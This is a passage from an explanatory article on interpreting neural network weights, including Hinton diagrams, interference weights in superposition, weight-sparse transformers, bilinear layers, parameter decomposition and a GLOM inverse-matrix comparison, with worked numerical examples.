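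In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions. When all the features were always active, it stored only the five most important, so the grid showed five squares on the diagonal. When the features were active less often, the network stored more of them, and entries appeared off the diagonal.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. If every direction has length 1, each entry of WᵀW is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81:

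```
         1      2      3      4      5
1:    1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31
2:    0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81  -0.81
3:   -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31  -0.81
4:   -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00   0.31
5:    0.31  -0.81  -0.81   0.31   1.00
```

In a Hinton diagram, each row would have one full white square, two black squares that cover 81% of their cells, and two white squares that cover 31%. The black squares appear because five directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. The features are independent, and the task is only to return each one unchanged. In the encoder of Ackley and colleagues, however, black squares marked units that competed, so a reader who interpreted these squares the same way would wrongly conclude that features 1 and 3 suppress each other.

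These entries cause little error as long as only one feature is active at a time. If only feature 1 is on, the sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and a bias of −0.31 would do the same to the small positive ones, but it would also reduce the correct output to 0.69. Lengthening every direction to about 1.20 and lowering the bias to −0.45 would restore that output to 1. Elhage and colleagues found a mild version of this adjustment in their trained networks.

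Without the adjustment, turning on features 1 and 3 together gives sums of 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. The largest output is for feature 2, which is off. When each feature is on 5% of the time, two or more are on in only about 2% of cases, so the network rarely makes this mistake, and in exchange it represents three extra features.

### Interference weights

The off-diagonal entries are examples of interference weights, connections that result from squeezing features together and serve no purpose in the task. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat WᵀW as a set of virtual weights between features and ask how to tell the useful ones from the rest.

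One way to tell useful weights from interference is to retrain the network from a different random start. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A reader could also have told most of them apart by size. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where the target was a random pattern of connections within groups of features. There the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small squares wouldn't have worked. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

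In a real language model, researchers first have to find the features. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), also from Anthropic, replaces a model's layers of hidden units with a "cross-layer transcoder", a second network that learns to imitate those layers using features that are easier to interpret. Multiplying out the matrices gives virtual weights between the learned features. The method draws a graph of the features involved in a single prompt rather than a general map of these weights, largely to avoid interference weights, as Olah and colleagues explain. The graph therefore explains the model's behavior only on that prompt. It resembles the contributions that Sanger measured in 1989, since a connection from an inactive feature contributes nothing.

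In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and replaced its hidden units with 4,096 learned features. They then multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

The word ACETYLCHOLINE illustrates the problem. The model can complete it after seeing it as far as "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. Both ends of the weight are tokens, so badly chosen features cannot explain its size.

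Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the increase in the model's error when one weight is removed, the same idea that Mozer and Smolensky applied to whole units in 1988. It is slow to compute for most of the weights, so the researchers also used effectiveness, an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w to a next-token score, it is

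½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the sending token or feature and p is the probability the model gives to the receiving token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08. The larger weight has almost no effect because other paths have already ruled its token out.

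Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and raised the correct "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. But the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, since they led to suitable Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text and were misleading, because a second set of position weights almost cancelled them.

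Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while raising the model's error by only about 0.01, from 3.38. That still left too many to read. Preserving just 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more weights than the original model had. Turner and colleagues concluded that researchers need a better set of features to solve this problem, rather than a better filter.

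### Training a model with very few weights

Researchers can also force most weights to be zero during training, instead of filtering them afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

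The researchers then tested the model on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error.

The circuit for closing quotes has nine connections, so one drawing can show every weight, with positive values in red and negative ones in blue. One unit activates for either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing quote. Together, the parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the nine in the drawing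 account for a fair amount of what those parts do.

Gao and colleagues tested their reading of another circuit by predicting a mistake the model would make. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore treat a very long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible drawing, because the prediction could have failed.

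The sparse models that yield these readable circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the level of the best models. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so it would be hard to read without knowing the task. A small circuit may also fail to match how the full model works. Drori repeated the method and, according to Turner and colleagues, found readable circuits with this problem.

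In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning outside a chosen task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where in the text the predictions changed. To test the rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, putting the weight back everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

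| Model | Weights whose rule passed on one new text | Weights whose rule passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter test widened the gap between sparse and ordinary models, because most of the apparent successes in the ordinary ones depended on the choice of text. In the sparse model trained on code, one unit responded to numbers, and each of its nine input weights had its own rule. Some of these rules were specific to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers, a distinction missing from the label "detects numbers". The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and even in the sparsest model most of the surviving weights had no reliable rule. The method could not find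 rules about grammar or meaning, so the true share of weights with reliable rules could be higher.

### Layers that multiply

A different kind of hidden layer can make multiplied weights readable. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, instead of passing one sum through a curve. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes the layer as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

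where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. An output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so one table of pairs describes it completely.

This avoids the blank picture that multiplied weights gave for the small network that detects a difference between two pixels. A bilinear unit can do the same task with weights of 1 and −1 in both of its sums, since it then computes (x₁ − x₂)². Its table is:

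```
 1  -1
-1   1
```

A Hinton diagram of this table has white squares where each pixel is paired with itself and black squares where the two pixels are paired with each other. The picture correctly shows that the output falls when both pixels are on.

A layer with 1,000 inputs has about 500,000 distinct pairs for each output, so researchers have to summarise these tables too. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) split each table into eigenvectors and found that a few often captured most of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. If the inputs are pixels, one can draw an eigenvector as a weight image. The layer squares the weighted sum, so an image and its negative have the same effect. In the two-pixel table, the only eigenvector that matters is proportional to (1, −1), or equally (−1, 1).

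Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform competitively with the usual kinds, but a model must include them from the start of training. In the earlier paper, weight decay and noise during training also gave clearer features. The method doesn't label the inputs, so in the middle of a language model, an eigenvector is a direction in the residual stream that someone still has to interpret.

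### Splitting the weights into components

Anyone who reads a Hinton diagram square by square assumes that single weights are the right pieces to look at. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes this point about the work of Rumelhart and others in the 1980s, and proposes learning the pieces instead. Its method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components are chosen to be as simple as possible, and so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

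A small matrix shows how the pieces can differ from the squares:

```
3   1       2   2        1  -1
0   2   =   1   1   +   -1   1
```

Only the first component contributes to the output when the two inputs are equal, and only the second when they are opposite. Each component has a connection from the first input to the second output, but the two cancel in the sum. A Hinton diagram of the full matrix therefore has an empty cell in the bottom left corner, which suggests that the first input doesn't affect the second output.

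Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the first version of this method was too slow and too sensitive to its settings for practical use. Their replacement removes components at random to learn which ones are needed for a given input. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better, but the networks it had worked on were only slightly larger than before. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a later version to a language model. Goodfire, the company behind this research, argues that the approach has an advantage over learned features because it applies equally to attention and to layers of hidden units.

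A sum of components may not be the right way to describe the weights. Olah and colleagues describe a network that has to double two features, which share one dimension in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so there aren't two components to add up. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim are concerned that a learned decomposition may partly reflect the pressure for few and simple components rather than how the network computes. Turner and colleagues expect interference to return once someone multiplies out the connections between components in different layers.

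### Comparing two networks with Hinton diagrams

A reader can check whether two matrices are alike without knowing what any weight means. Modi and Rawat (2026) used Hinton diagrams for this in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*. Their vision system follows GLOM, a design Hinton proposed in 2021 for representing objects and their parts. One network turns a list of numbers describing a part, such as a nose, into a list describing the whole face, and a second network does the reverse.

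If the two networks agree perfectly, the second undoes the first, so its weight matrix W_b should be the inverse of the first network's matrix W_f. Modi and Rawat gave both networks random weights, froze the first and trained the second. They then drew W_f⁻¹ above W_b for each of three layers. The colours matched in every square, but some sizes differed. Other random starts and runs of more than a million steps gave results they call "somewhat consistent".

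The diagrams are good evidence that training moved W_b towards the inverse. They aren't evidence that agreement between parts and wholes produces this result by itself, because the training error included the term

‖W_f W_b − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This term is zero only when W_b is the inverse. To find out what agreement does alone, one would have to train the second network without it.

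Matching colours can also hide a poor inverse. Suppose W_f has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9s elsewhere. The inverse and a close imitation are:

```
inverse:    5.26  -4.74        imitation:    5.26  -4.24
           -4.74   5.26                     -4.24   5.26
```

All four signs match, and the sides of the imitation's black squares are only about 5% shorter, which few people would notice. But multiplying W_f by the imitation gives 1.44 on the diagonal instead of 1, and 0.49 off the diagonal instead of 0.

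Modi and Rawat give no numerical score for the match. The size of W_f W_b − I after training would show how well paired layers invert each other. Comparing the share of matching signs with the half expected from an untrained network would show how much of the agreement came from training. Modi and Rawat report in one place that the weights differ in size only in the third layer, and in another that they are also weaker in the second. Measurements would also settle this inconsistency. Because the networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, one could also send new parts through both networks and measure how closely the output matches the original.

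Modi and Rawat also take a more speculative idea from the same diagrams. The top left square is white in the first layer, black in the second and white in the third, and they suggest that weights might alternate from layer to layer like a wave. If the signs were random, about a quarter of the squares would still alternate across three layers, so to support the idea they would have to count the alternating squares in the whole figure and find clearly more than that.
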